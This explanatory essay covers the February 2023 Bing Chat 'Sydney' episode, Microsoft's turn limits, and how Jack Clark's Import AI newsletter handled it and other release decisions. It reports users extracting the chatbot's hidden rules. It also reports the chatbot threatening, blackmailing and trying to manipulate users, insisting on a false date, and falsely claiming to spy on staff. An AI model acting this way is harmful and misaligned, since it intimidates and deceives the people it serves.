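# Import AI and the Bing Chat "Sydney" episode of February 2023

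## What Bing Chat did in February 2023 and how Microsoft responded

In February 2023, Microsoft's new search chatbot threatened some of its first users and declared its love to another. Jack Clark mentioned the episode once that month in his AI research newsletter, Import AI, when *Import AI 318* listed "the Bing/Sidney AI rollout" among the things that had inspired a short story. Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a former policy director of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. More than 100,000 people read his newsletter every week, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

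### The launch and the hidden instructions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The program runs on a large language model, a system that learns to write and converse by training on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Because such a model will continue abusive text as readily as any other, OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model further by rewarding answers people rate well. Microsoft had already invested billions of dollars in OpenAI (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*) and wanted the same technology in its search engine.

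Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and called it an "AI copilot for the web" (Microsoft, 2023). Its chatbot, Bing Chat, could search the web during a conversation and use the results in its replies, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. People joined from a waiting list, and after two weeks more than a million of them, in 169 countries, had access, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*.

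The first complaints concerned accuracy. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) collected the early reports in *Bing*, a blog post of 15 February. They included Dmitri Brereton's check of the launch demonstration, which found that Bing had made up many of the figures in a comparison of two clothing companies. For instance, it gave Lululemon's earnings as $1.65 a share when they were $2.00.

Meanwhile, users had got the chatbot to print its own instructions. Microsoft had written these rules to guide the model's replies, and the software inserted them before every conversation, where users couldn't see them. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, obtained a copy and posted it on Twitter. Willison considered whether the model had made up the text, but thought it was genuine because several other people had extracted effectively the same text using different methods.

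The rules gave the chatbot's code name as Sydney and told it not to disclose the name. It was to introduce itself as Bing. Its answers should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". It could run up to three searches for each reply, and it needed them, because its built-in knowledge stopped at some point in 2021. If anyone asked for the rules, it was to decline, on the ground that they were "confidential and permanent". The chatbot nonetheless gave the name Sydney to many people, and the name stuck to the behaviour that followed. (Clark spells it "Sidney", as did a user in India who had complained on a forum about an earlier test version in November 2022, a post that Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, dug out again.)

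### Three conversations

On 12 February a Reddit user asked Bing Chat where *Avatar* was showing, meaning the sequel, *The Way of Water*, which had opened two months earlier. Bing replied that the film had not come out yet and was due on 16 December 2022. Asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that December 2022 was therefore in the past, Bing said it was February 2022 instead of correcting its claim about the film.

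The user said that it was 2023, and Bing answered, "Please trust me, I'm Bing, and I know the date." The user's phone also showed 2023, so Bing suggested that the phone might have a virus. A few messages later, it criticized the user for being rude: "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot." Finally, it demanded that the user apologize or change the subject, and the screen showed a button with a ready-made confession.

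The leaked rules probably explain the original error. They put the end of the model's training text in 2021, so that text described the sequel only as an upcoming film, and everything the model had learned about the date pointed to an earlier year. The hostility is harder to explain. The evidence for this conversation is also weaker than for the other two, since it consists of screenshots from a pseudonymous account. The Washington Post could not verify them, according to its report, which The Day ran as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Willison judged them real because they matched other people's experience and the account's history looked ordinary. The business press was covering similar complaints by 14 February, when Pringle (2023) reported on the confusion over the year in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*.

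Five days after obtaining the rules, von Hagen gave Bing his name, asked for its honest opinion of him, and asked whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing searched the web for him and found his tweets about the leak. Its reply, which ended with a smiling emoji, described him as curious and intelligent and also as a potential threat. It told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you". It said it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

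Published versions of this answer differ. In TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, Bing calls von Hagen a threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", while Willison's text has "integrity and safety" and the Post's has "security and privacy". Von Hagen evidently asked the question more than once and got a similar threat each time, so it was probably not a one-off reply. The following week, Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* reported a further exchange in which he told the chatbot that it was bluffing. It replied that it could publish his personal information and ruin his chances of a job or a degree.

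Bing Chat had no means of doing any of this. It could only search and write, and the leaked rules confined its actions to the chat box. Von Hagen told TIME that he felt in no personal danger for that reason, though he was "scared in the long term". Others received similar messages that week. The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded his screen as the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" and then deleted the message. A journalist at The Verge, a technology site, received a message saying that the chatbot had spied on Microsoft's staff through their webcams, but there was no evidence that it had.

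On the evening of Tuesday 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for about two hours, and this conversation made the episode famous. He had liked the new Bing so much at first that he announced he was making it his default search engine. The Times published his account with the transcript on 16 February and put the story on its front page.

Roose steered the conversation by asking the chatbot to answer as a hypothetical "shadow" personality, as LBC's *Rogue AI chatbot declares love for user* (2023) described. He later admitted that he had been trying to push it out of its comfort zone. In this role, Bing wrote "I want to break my rules" and "I want to be alive". Its list of dark wishes included making a deadly virus, stealing nuclear codes and getting people to argue until they killed each other. Taken alone, these passages prove little,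 because a text predictor will produce a rebellious AI's secret desires when asked for them, and science fiction supplies plenty of examples.

Roose had asked about the chatbot's shadow self, but he had not asked for the declarations of love that followed. The chatbot told him that it was Sydney, that it was in love with him, that his wife did not love him, and that he should leave her. He tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. According to WGBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), Bing gave him a sensible list of things to consider and then wrote, "I just want to love you". Roose wrote that the evening had left him "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", and he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

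### Microsoft's explanation

Before Roose's article appeared, Microsoft had already given its account in a post of 15 February, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It conceded that in "extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" Bing could become repetitive, or that users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model at times mirrors the user's tone, including hostility or intimacy. Microsoft thought that this mirroring took "a lot of prompting" and that most people would never see it. It thanked the users who were testing the service's limits and mentioned that a few sessions had lasted two hours.

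The same day, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose much the same thing, that the more a user teases the model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. He said this sort of conversation would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of search, made the same point and said the company did not regret the release.

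This explanation fits Roose's conversation well, and it may fit the quarrel over *Avatar*, in which the chatbot's tone hardened as the user kept contradicting it. It does not fit von Hagen's exchange. His question was pointed but civil, and the reply opened with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the chatbot was supposed to use only at the start of a conversation, according to the leaked rules. So the threat seems to have come in the first reply, with no long session to confuse the model and no hostile tone to copy. The model did have a set of rules marked confidential and search results about von Hagen, who had published them.

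Microsoft also reported that 71% of testers' ratings of the AI-powered answers were a "thumbs up". When it repeated the figure a week later, it tied it to the new "search and answers capabilities". A good rating for a summary of search results doesn't show what the tester thought of an hour-long conversation, though the figure is sometimes taken as a verdict on the chatbot.

### The turn limits

On Friday 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a limit of 5 chat turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one user message and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the old one. The company said that the great majority of people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If each user message and each reply counted as a separate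 message, 50 messages would be 25 turns, so the 1% would exclude conversations of 15 to 24 turns, which had already reached the length Microsoft had identified as risky. Even 1% would be ten thousand conversations if a million testers had one each.

Such a blunt measure would work because of what the model receives at each turn. A language model of this kind has no memory of a conversation from one message to the next. Each time the user writes, the software gives it the context, which is the whole text so far: Microsoft's hidden rules, the user's messages, any search results, and the model's own earlier replies. The model then continues that text. The AI Incident Database's *Improv AI* compares the process to improvised theatre, where an actor accepts any premise a partner offers and builds on it.

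At the first turn, Microsoft's rules made up most of the context. After two hours with Roose, they were a few paragraphs at the top of a very long document, most of it about forbidden wishes and love. The most likely continuation of a love scene is more of the same, and a single question about rakes did little to change that. The *Avatar* argument followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Once the text contained several replies in which Bing said it was right and the user was wrong, Bing had those as a precedent for each new reply.

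Clearing the context removes the precedents and leaves only the rules. Another Reddit user had found by accident that nothing carries over between sessions, after asking Bing to recall their last one. Bing replied that it could, but produced an empty box. When told that it was designed to forget, it wrote a long lament that included the line "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Willison, who reprinted the exchange, warned against reading it as a machine's existential crisis. He saw a language model predicting the next words after having "absorbed far too much schlocky science fiction".

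What a language model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Neither the turn limit nor clicking the broom changed Bing Chat's weights. The limit made certain contexts hard to reach, but given the same context, the model would still tend to continue it in the same way.

The five-turn cap would have limited some of these conversations but not others. Roose's could not have happened under it. The *Avatar* quarrel would have ended no later than "Please trust me, I'm Bing", the reply to the user's fifth message in Willison's abridged version. The user would still have been given the wrong date, but Bing would not have gone on to lecture the user about manners. The cap would not have affected von Hagen's exchange, because his question took only one turn.

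Users complained on social media about the restriction, and Microsoft began to loosen it within days. The following week it allowed 6 turns a session and 60 a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Microsoft said it intended to bring back longer chats. It also added a counter under each reply showing how many turns remained, and a tone setting that ranged from "Precise" to "Creative". On 24 February the daily limit rose to 100, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*. On 8 March Mehdi announced 10 turns a session and 120 a day. In a post reproduced in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*, he credited "steady progress with quality of experience" but did not say what the engineers had changed.

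Windows Central reported the next increase in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, and by late March the limits were 20 per session and 200 per day. Sessions could now run past 15 questions, the point at which Microsoft had said the problems began, so the company was presumably relying by then on something besides the cap.

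## What Import AI printed about Sydney

Clark published two issues of Import AI in February 2023. *Import AI 317* (2023) came out on Monday 6 February, the day before Microsoft opened its preview. Issue 318 followed on 20 February, four days after Roose's transcript went online and three days after the turn limits took effect. *Import AI 319* (2023) came out on 6 March. There were no issues in between, so issue 318 was Clark's only chance to cover the episode in the newsletter while it was front-page news.

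### The news items

In a typical issue, Clark summarizes a handful of recent papers and announcements, usually with a paragraph headed "Why this matters". He closes with a short science fiction story under the title Tech Tales, followed by a list of what inspired it. None of the news items in issues 316 to 319 concerns Bing Chat, Roose's conversation with it or Microsoft's limits on the chatbot.

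The first two of these issues came out too early to cover Sydney. *Import AI 316* (2023), dated 30 January, covered a copyright suit against the company behind an image generator, a DeepMind agent that adapts to new tasks about as fast as people do, and a way to locate people through walls using wifi. It also covered new object detection software, the cost of training an image generator, and MusicLM, Google's unreleased music model. In issue 317, Clark wrote about scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with more data and computing power), a DeepMind method that makes text generation at least twice as fast, the misuse of a voice-cloning tool, and a Māori language organization's criticism of OpenAI's speech recognition software.

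Issue 318 had five items, and three of them came close to the subject of Bing Chat. One described how the Chinese video company Kuaishou trains its recommendation system to bring users back to the app sooner, which Clark called a way to "automatically harvest the attention of people across the world". Another was about Toolformer, a Facebook language model that learns when to use outside tools such as a calculator or a Wikipedia search engine. Clark wrote in the issue, "If it acts like intelligence and responds like intelligence, maybe it is intelligence?" He did not mention Bing Chat, which was also a language model with a search engine attached and was by then the most talked-about one in the world.

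The third was about the head of the social network Gab, who wanted to build a Christian language model because he found the existing ones too liberal. Clark listed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Facebook's BlenderBot, followed by "etc", as examples of the systems that had provoked this reaction, but he did not name Bing. The other two items covered a video editing model and a set of test tasks for robots.

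Issue 319 does not mention Bing, although Clark had had two more weeks to write about it. He covered a very large Google vision model, a training algorithm that Google had found by automated search, a proposal for a British state-run AI system, the leak of Facebook's LLaMA model weights, and a deal between Amazon and the AI company Hugging Face. A remark in the issue shows that he wrote part of it at the end of February, when Microsoft was already loosening its limits on Bing. Issues 320, 321 and 322, which run to 27 March, do not mention Bing either.

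Clark also sent the newsletter out by email, and the emails could have contained items missing from the website. No emailed copy of issues 316 to 319 has turned up, and those issues probably had no Substack edition. The website first announced the move to Substack in *Import AI 320*, and on 7 March another newsletter writer, Michael Spencer, welcomed *Import AI* there in a tweet saying that Clark had "finally made a Substack". Issue 321 survives in both versions, and the Substack edition has the same items as the website. The February emails therefore probably contained no item on Bing that is missing from the website.

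Clark posted one widely shared Twitter thread during those weeks. According to The Independent's *AI has started to display ‘compounding exponential’ progress*, he predicted that progress over the next few years would be such that it "intuitively feels nuts", and said he was trying to be "mask off" about his views in 2023 because there was only "a very tiny sliver of time" in which to prepare. The newspaper's picture caption mentions that Microsoft was adding ChatGPT technology to Bing, but the passages it quotes from Clark do not mention Bing. Clark posted the thread on 12 February, two days before Roose's conversation, so those passages could hardly be about Sydney's threats. No post of his about Bing Chat has turned up from the weeks that followed, though single tweets are easy to miss.

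### The story in issue 318

Clark wrote the Tech Tales story, "Theistic Beliefs and AI Systems in the 21st Century", as a scholarly study dated 18 years after an event called Consciousness Initiation. The study's fictional author, "GEN-7811", is evidently a machine.

In the story, an AI system called O.S.1 becomes conscious and nobody notices for several years. People are confused about whether this has happened and how to test for it. The few who work it out try to keep it secret, but the news leaks. Crowds of people then want to talk to O.S.1, so GenMax, the company that operates it, expands access.

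The study compares what users typed before and after the news. Before, they asked O.S.1 to book a meeting with Alexander on Friday, edit a book chapter, or tell them what to do about a suspect slice of pizza. Afterwards, they asked, "Would you kill me to save your own life?" and "Do you have a soul". One user called it demonic, and another professed love and begged to be uploaded. GEN-7811 describes this as a shift from "management requests" to "personality exploration".

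New religions form around O.S.1. Every believer can talk to the god directly, so worship becomes private. People meet to compare experiences, but each feels that their own O.S.1 is slightly different from everyone else's. Disagreements within the worship groups turn violent. After the fifth killing of one human by another, O.S.1 goes offline to the public, though Clark does not say who decided this, and the study ends.

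The list of inspirations begins with "Watching people react to the Bing/Sidney AI rollout and winding the clock forward". It then covers how AI may confront human ideas of religion, the likelihood that machines will soon write more of history than people do, and what machines might find interesting about the present. The last entry is "commercial incentives".

The first entry shows that it was the people who had caught Clark's attention. The story bears this out, since O.S.1 has no lines in it and every sample in the study is something a user typed. O.S.1 doesn't threaten anyone, and the people who die are killed by other people. Press coverage of Sydney, by contrast, quoted the chatbot at length, often with much less about what the user had written to prompt it.

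The story doesn't pass judgment on Microsoft. The phrase "commercial incentives" appears at the end of a list, with no company attached and no claim about what the incentives did. It most naturally describes GenMax, which responds to the discovery of a conscious machine by selling more access to it, and a reader may well see Microsoft in GenMax. But Clark had been writing about commercial pressure before Bing Chat existed. The list under the story in issue 316, about a company that pays people to tell a machine about their traumas, includes "the infernal logic of markets". The religious theme also predates the Bing launch, since "theism and AI" is on the list in issue 317.

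The story also doesn't imply that Clark thought Sydney was conscious. O.S.1 is conscious as a premise of the story, and "winding the clock forward" places it some way into the future.

### Parallels with the episode

Clark did not explain the story any further, so any closer match between it and the news is a reader's inference, though some are hard to miss. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first treated the quarrel over *Avatar* as another factual error. About a day later he had moved from management requests to personality exploration, writing that "the entire focus on facts" was missing the point and that talking to Sydney had been the most "mind-blowing computer experience" of his life.

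The sample questions also resemble the ones people were asking Bing. Von Hagen had asked the chatbot whether its rules mattered more than not harming him, and Willison used part of its answer as the headline of his post. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1*, a round-up of that week's events, mentions a conversation in which Bing seemed to argue that it had a soul and so nobody should harm it. Clark reversed Sydney's declaration of love to Roose by having a user in the story declare love to the machine.

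The belief that one's own O.S.1 is special also has a counterpart in the Sydney episode. Thompson coaxed out a persona called Venom by asking Sydney to imagine an AI that was its opposite. According to Mowshowitz, Thompson compared the process to a video game in which the player has to unlock Sydney again after each setback. The chatbot told another user, Adam, that he was its favourite and that it would always remember him. It then produced summaries of conversations from Halloween and Christmas, before he could have had any. The worshippers in the story are right in a way, because although everyone who used Bing Chat was talking to the same model, two people who steered it differently for an hour got quite different characters.

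The ending, in which O.S.1 is withdrawn, is a weaker match. It could be a comment on the turn limits Microsoft put on Bing Chat three days before the issue came out, but Clark may have finished the story before Microsoft announced them. He could also have taken the idea from the voice-cloning tool, since he had reported two weeks earlier that its makers closed off free access after people abused it.

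### Why Clark passed over OpenAI's releases

A month later, Clark gave a general explanation that bears on the missing news item. In *Import AI 321*, dated 21 March, he introduced his piece on OpenAI's newly announced GPT-4 by writing, "I rarely write about OpenAI releases". His reasons were that he used to work there and that OpenAI's products got so much publicity that there was "relatively little value add I can provide". He named one recent exception, the speech recognition software Whisper, and made another for GPT-4.

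Clark was not talking about Bing Chat, a Microsoft product built on an OpenAI model, and his past at OpenAI explains only part of the silence. *Things will be weird. Be not afraid*, his introduction to the newsletter, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Bloomberg and The Register (a technology news site) as his employers, but not Microsoft. Microsoft wrote the hidden rules, chose the launch date and set the limits, and Clark could have discussed all of that without judging former colleagues. It would have been harder to explain why the chatbot behaved as it did without discussing how OpenAI had trained the model and what it had given Microsoft.

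The publicity is a better explanation. Thompson wrote about Bing Chat four days in a row. Mowshowitz could draw on a list of ten alarming conversations already posted on the forum LessWrong, and he added others, including one in which the chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. Clark says Import AI exists to correct "information asymmetries", meaning that a few people know what is going on in AI and most do not, and by 20 February little of that asymmetry remained about Sydney.

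Clark covered products as well as research. Issue 318 included a video editing model that had only a launch page and a promise of a paper to come. So the lack of a Microsoft paper on Bing Chat would not by itself have put it outside the newsletter's scope.

Another possible reason, which Clark did not give, is that Anthropic was a competitor. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) recounts that Dario Amodei founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. In February 2023 it was developing its own chatbot, Claude, to rival ChatGPT. Anything Clark wrote about Bing Chat's failures would have been a rival's criticism, and it could have embarrassed him later if Claude failed in similar ways. Roose later spent several weeks at Anthropic, and his article *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*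 describes staff worrying before a launch that Claude might threaten or harass people and create "a Bing-style P.R. headache".

But competition can't be the whole explanation, because Clark criticized other rivals. He complained about Google's handling of MusicLM in issue 316 and about Facebook's release of LLaMA in issue 319. If he held back on Bing for business reasons, he was being more careful with Microsoft and OpenAI than with other rivals, and nothing he published in those weeks settles whether he was.

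### Attachment after Sydney

Clark returned to the subject of the story in the news items of *Import AI 322*, on 27 March. He reported that Character.ai, a startup founded by former Google researchers, had raised money and released a new model for its AI characters. The company had built its earlier model for entertainment, roleplay and "emotional connections", and was now adding help with emails and exam preparation. O.S.1's users in the story had moved in the opposite direction, from errands to intimacy.

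Clark asked the new assistant one of his regular test questions, how many helicopters it could eat in one sitting. It advised against eating helicopters, but he had wanted it to point out that nobody can. He was more interested in how such characters would affect people. Under the heading "parasocial relationships for the people" (a parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, like a fan's to a film star), he predicted that children would grow up in "a world that crackles with simulated sentience" and form "intimate emotional relationships with beings made of bits", perhaps more of them than with other humans.

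This forecast is much more direct than anything he had printed about Sydney. He makes it in his own voice and names the company, although he doesn't say whether the company should be doing this. He doesn't mention Bing, even as an example of a chatbot that had told a user it loved him.

The same issue has an item on whether AI systems could one day be moral patients, beings whose suffering counts. Clark wrote that he had discussed this over lunch for years with colleagues at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and that he was most scared by the lack of a good way to test for it. The humans in the O.S.1 story also lack a good test.

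Clark has continued to follow the subject. In late summer 2025, *Import AI* covered chatbots and mental health in issue 424 and a test for emotional attachment in issue 427. Families sued Character.AI over the deaths of underage users. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026).

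## What Clark wrote about releasing AI under competition

In his news items from those weeks, Clark wrote about four other companies' decisions to release or withhold an AI system, but he did not mention Bing. Those items are more relevant to Microsoft's launch than anything he printed about Bing itself.

### Google's unreleased music model

MusicLM turns a written description or a hummed tune into music. Clark called the results "astounding" in issue 316, on 30 January 2023. Google published examples and a paper, but wrote that it had "no plans to release models at this point".

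Clark thought this was because Google was afraid, "as it should be", of tackling questions about what such a model was for. The model might enrich people's experience of music, or it might let companies slice up human creativity and sell it back to people. It might also keep culture stuck in the past. He expected these questions to stay unresolved for as long as society left AI to "a tiny group of companies following the logic of markets", and he wondered what "publicly funded research collectives" would do with the same models.

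Clark ended the item by complaining that the "21st century is being delayed" because corporations build incredible things and then decide that the questions are too big to be worth the risk. He wrote that the future was already here, but "locked up in a datacenter".

Willison (2023) posted this last passage on his blog on 5 February, two days before Microsoft opened the Bing preview. In the full item, Clark accepted that Google had reason to be afraid, and he wanted a different kind of institution, rather than a braver company, to make the decision. Without that context, the passage sounds impatient, and a reader could wrongly conclude that Clark wanted the kind of boldness Microsoft showed with its launch.

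### A voice tool and a leaked language model

In issue 317, on 6 February, Clark covered the abuse of a voice-cloning tool from the startup ElevenLabs, under the line "why we can't have nice things". The tool could clone a voice from about a minute of audio, and ElevenLabs had promoted it by opening it to everyone. The company said that "free, anonymous accounts" had generated malicious content, so it introduced a paid tier, traced harmful recordings to the accounts that made them, and banned those accounts.

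Clark blamed users for the abuse of ElevenLabs' voice tool and did not ask whether the company should have foreseen it. He was more interested that a capability that once took an intelligence agency's secret programme was now on open sale. Two weeks later, Microsoft went through a similar sequence of public launch, trouble and restrictions. But the voice tool did what malicious users told it to do, while Bing threatened von Hagen in reply to a civil question, so Clark's mild treatment of ElevenLabs is a poor guide to what he thought of Microsoft.

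ElevenLabs could change its terms because it ran the software itself. Meta gave up that option with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, when it sent the weights (the parameters' values) to researchers who filled in a form. Last Week in AI (2023) reported that Meta's stated aim was "further democratizing access". On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, The Verge reported. Clark had bet $100 in his draft of issue 319 that the weights would be on a file-sharing network within six months, and he left the bet in the published issue with "haha" added.

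Clark worried that, because nobody knows everything a new model can do, every extra copy gives someone another chance to discover "a genuinely dangerous feature". Many people in AI policy want to control how models spread for this reason. Google had kept control of PaLM, which was about as capable as Meta's LLaMA, but anyone with LLaMA's weights could run it unsupervised. Meta had therefore shortened the time it takes for an ability developed at a leading laboratory to reach "the ungovernable open internet".

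Clark wrote that Meta could stand out by being more open with LLaMA because its rivals kept their best models closed. He thought the next company to try this would have to go further, and he expected a fully open model soon, probably from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He called this movement "from maximal control to maximal diffusion" a kind of "race to the bottom", but wrote that he was not claiming it was "necessarily bad per se". He expected people to do a great deal of good science with LLaMA.

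Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the same phrase differently, to mean companies competing to release products as fast as possible without minding the risks, according to Fortune (2025). Bing Chat might belong in that race, but not in the one Clark described, because Microsoft never gave out the weights. That is also why its turn limits worked, whereas nobody could have imposed a five-turn cap on LLaMA once people had copies on their own computers.

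Copies of LLaMA soon spread, and in issue 320 Clark reported that people were running two of the models on a MacBook. He called the leak "a lab leak for AI" and thanked Facebook for the "upsides and downsides of this uncontrolled experiment". He guessed that someone would use LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT within a couple of months. By his next issue, Stanford researchers had spent about $600 training a small LLaMA model on answers from one of OpenAI's commercial models. In blind comparisons between the two, the Stanford model won 90 times and OpenAI's won 89 times. OpenAI's terms forbade building a competing product this way, but Clark pointed out that criminals would not care about the terms.

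Issue 319 closes with a story about competition. Its narrator dreams that the Moon is made of gold. He thinks people would have reached it sooner, and the racers would have understood that only one of them could own it, since sharing the gold among all of humanity would destroy its value. The winner fortifies the Moon and ships slices of it home as bribes. Others ask why the owner can't let go, but nobody listens. Eventually a movement forms to blow up the Moon, arguing that a broken planet is better than "a golden emperor".

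Clark listed "Race dynamics and AGI" first among the story's inspirations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the mental work people do. Race dynamics are the pressure on developers to release sooner or take less care because a rival may get ahead. He wrote the story after a policy conference where people complained about "seemingly hopeless government capacity". The trouble in the story comes from what the winner does after the race to the Moon, not from anyone taking too little care during it.

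In the story in issue 317, officials hastily start an enormous training run because they fear that someone else is ahead and that it may already be too late. But the competitors include governments, and no company is rushing out a product.

### GPT-4 and Bing

Clark wrote about GPT-4 in issue 321, a week after OpenAI announced it on 14 March 2023. He first explained why he usually did not cover OpenAI's releases. The company had not disclosed how much data or computing power it had used, apparently for reasons of competition and safety, but Clark was more concerned about what OpenAI itself did not know.

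GPT-4 did much better than earlier models on hard tests, accepted images as well as text, and could take in far longer documents. Each change allowed uses that nobody had tried, and combining them allowed more. Clark called a released model's undiscovered abilities a capability overhang. He wrote that "neither OpenAI or its various deployment partners have a clue" how far GPT-4's abilities extended, so nobody knew the full range of possible harms either. He called the uses people saw in March "the comparatively dumb ones" and said the public would find the rest over months and years.

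A single private company controlled GPT-4's weights and set the conditions for others' access. Clark thought this made the model more like a refinery owned by one of the giant early oil companies than ordinary subscription software. Those companies had provoked a political reaction, including antitrust law, and he expected something similar once people understood what GPT-4 was.

In the next item, Clark discussed James Phillips, a former science adviser to the British prime minister, who wanted Britain to build its own AI supercomputers and a public research laboratory. Phillips estimated that one Californian company was training a single model with at least 25 times the computing power available through the entire British state. Clark found his proposals "pretty sensible". He was perplexed that governments were standing by while companies acquired "hard political power", because he thought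 history showed that this ended in "messy revolutions" or "a wild overreaction by the state".

Bing Chat had run on GPT-4 since its launch. Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft confirmed this on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, saying that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had used an early version of the model. GeekWire noted that people had largely assumed this already. Sydney's bad behavior therefore came from an early version of GPT-4, a month before OpenAI announced the model, and Microsoft was the best-known of OpenAI's deployment partners.

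This makes Clark's sentence the closest he came to judging Sydney. Taken with Mehdi's confirmation, it means that Microsoft gave more than a million people a model whose abilities neither it nor OpenAI fully knew. Kevin Scott of Microsoft had come close to saying so when, to explain what had happened, he told Roose that conversations like Roose's with Sydney were impossible to discover in the lab. Clark was warning about what might happen next.

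Clark stopped well short of a verdict. He didn't name Bing or Microsoft, he was writing about abilities that nobody had found yet, and he said GPT-3 had had the same overhang. He also wasn't accusing anyone of carelessness, since more testing would have reduced the overhang without removing it. Amodei said much the same about his own company's models in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Researchers and governments can test a model in advance, he said, but nobody truly knows what it can do until a million people have it.

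### Whether Clark had one position

Clark faulted Google for withholding a model and Meta for releasing one, and he was uneasy about OpenAI's middle course of selling controlled access. He never set out a rule for releasing models, and he didn't specify in any of the four items what tests a developer should run before a launch or how long it should wait. In issue 320, he applauded a warning from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to companies that exaggerate what their AI can do or spend too little on analysing its risks, but he commented only on the exaggeration.

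Clark's items are more consistent with each other if his complaint was about who decides whether to release a model. He put this most clearly in issue 317, when he discussed the Māori language organization's criticism of Whisper. He was not sure he accepted the criticism, but he thought one part of it was true: by giving Whisper away, OpenAI had made "a unilateral decision that alters the operating environment for everyone". The same objection applies to Google's decision to keep MusicLM from outside users and Meta's decision to distribute LLaMA, since each company decided alone. By this standard, Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat was also a unilateral decision, and would have been even if the chatbot had behaved perfectly.

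The LLaMA leak fits this reading least well. Clark did not welcome it, even though it put a strong model in everyone's hands, because afterward nobody could decide anything. If he had worried only about a few companies holding too much power, he should have welcomed it. His remedies have the same difficulty, since in issue 317 he suggested "equipping a broader range of actors" to build and deploy large systems, but a month later he warned that governance becomes harder as models multiply. Both worries were already in issue 316. In the item just before the one on MusicLM, he reported that training an image generator could cost as little as $160,000, and wrote that if many people could afford this, "governance goes out the window".

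Only public institutions address both worries, because a state laboratory would end the companies' monopoly on such decisions without giving everyone the weights. Clark leaned toward this remedy in January, with his research collectives, and again in March, with Phillips's plan. But when writing about Whisper, he conceded that "lots of progress seems to take the form of unilateral decisions", and he wasn't sure what anyone could do about it. He consistently worried about private control but did not yet have a policy on releases.

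### Anthropic's own choices

Anthropic, Clark's employer, had faced the same choice as Google. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its statement *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023). Clark's complaint in January 2023 about a future locked up in a datacenter therefore applied to Anthropic as well as Google, though he did not mention this in the item.

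The statement warned that rapid progress could set off "competitive races" in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. It named no examples, although Bing Chat was then a month old. It also said that Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Claude launched publicly on 14 March, the same day as GPT-4. In *Google-backed Anthropic launches Claude, an AI chatbot that's easier to talk to*, Roth reported the company's claim that Claude was "less likely to produce harmful outputs" than some competitors, and gave Bing as an example.

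Amodei told the story more fully in February 2026, on the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast. According to NDTV, he said that Anthropic had held Claude back because releasing it might "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Then another company released its chatbot, the race began anyway, and Anthropic felt free to follow. He thought the world had "probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI. He called the situation a "one-time overhang", apparently because a few companies could see how powerful the models were while the public could not. Clark uses "capability overhang" differently, to mean abilities that even the developer hasn't found.

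The central fact is well supported, because Anthropic had put it in writing three years earlier, but the details are less firm. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the delay was roughly six months and gave uncertainty about Claude's safety as another reason for it. The time from training to public launch was closer to a year. The commercial cost is Amodei's own estimate. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), he gave it after Kamath told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, and he asked to be judged by his company's actions.

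Those actions support both sides of the argument. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, which is more than most companies have done. But every company except the first can argue that the race has already started and that it may as well join. If they all reason this way, restraint lasts only until one of them abandons it. The pressure hasn't eased since. According to a news summary published alongside Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), in the week of the podcast Anthropic removed a binding commitment to halt development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more dangerous models.

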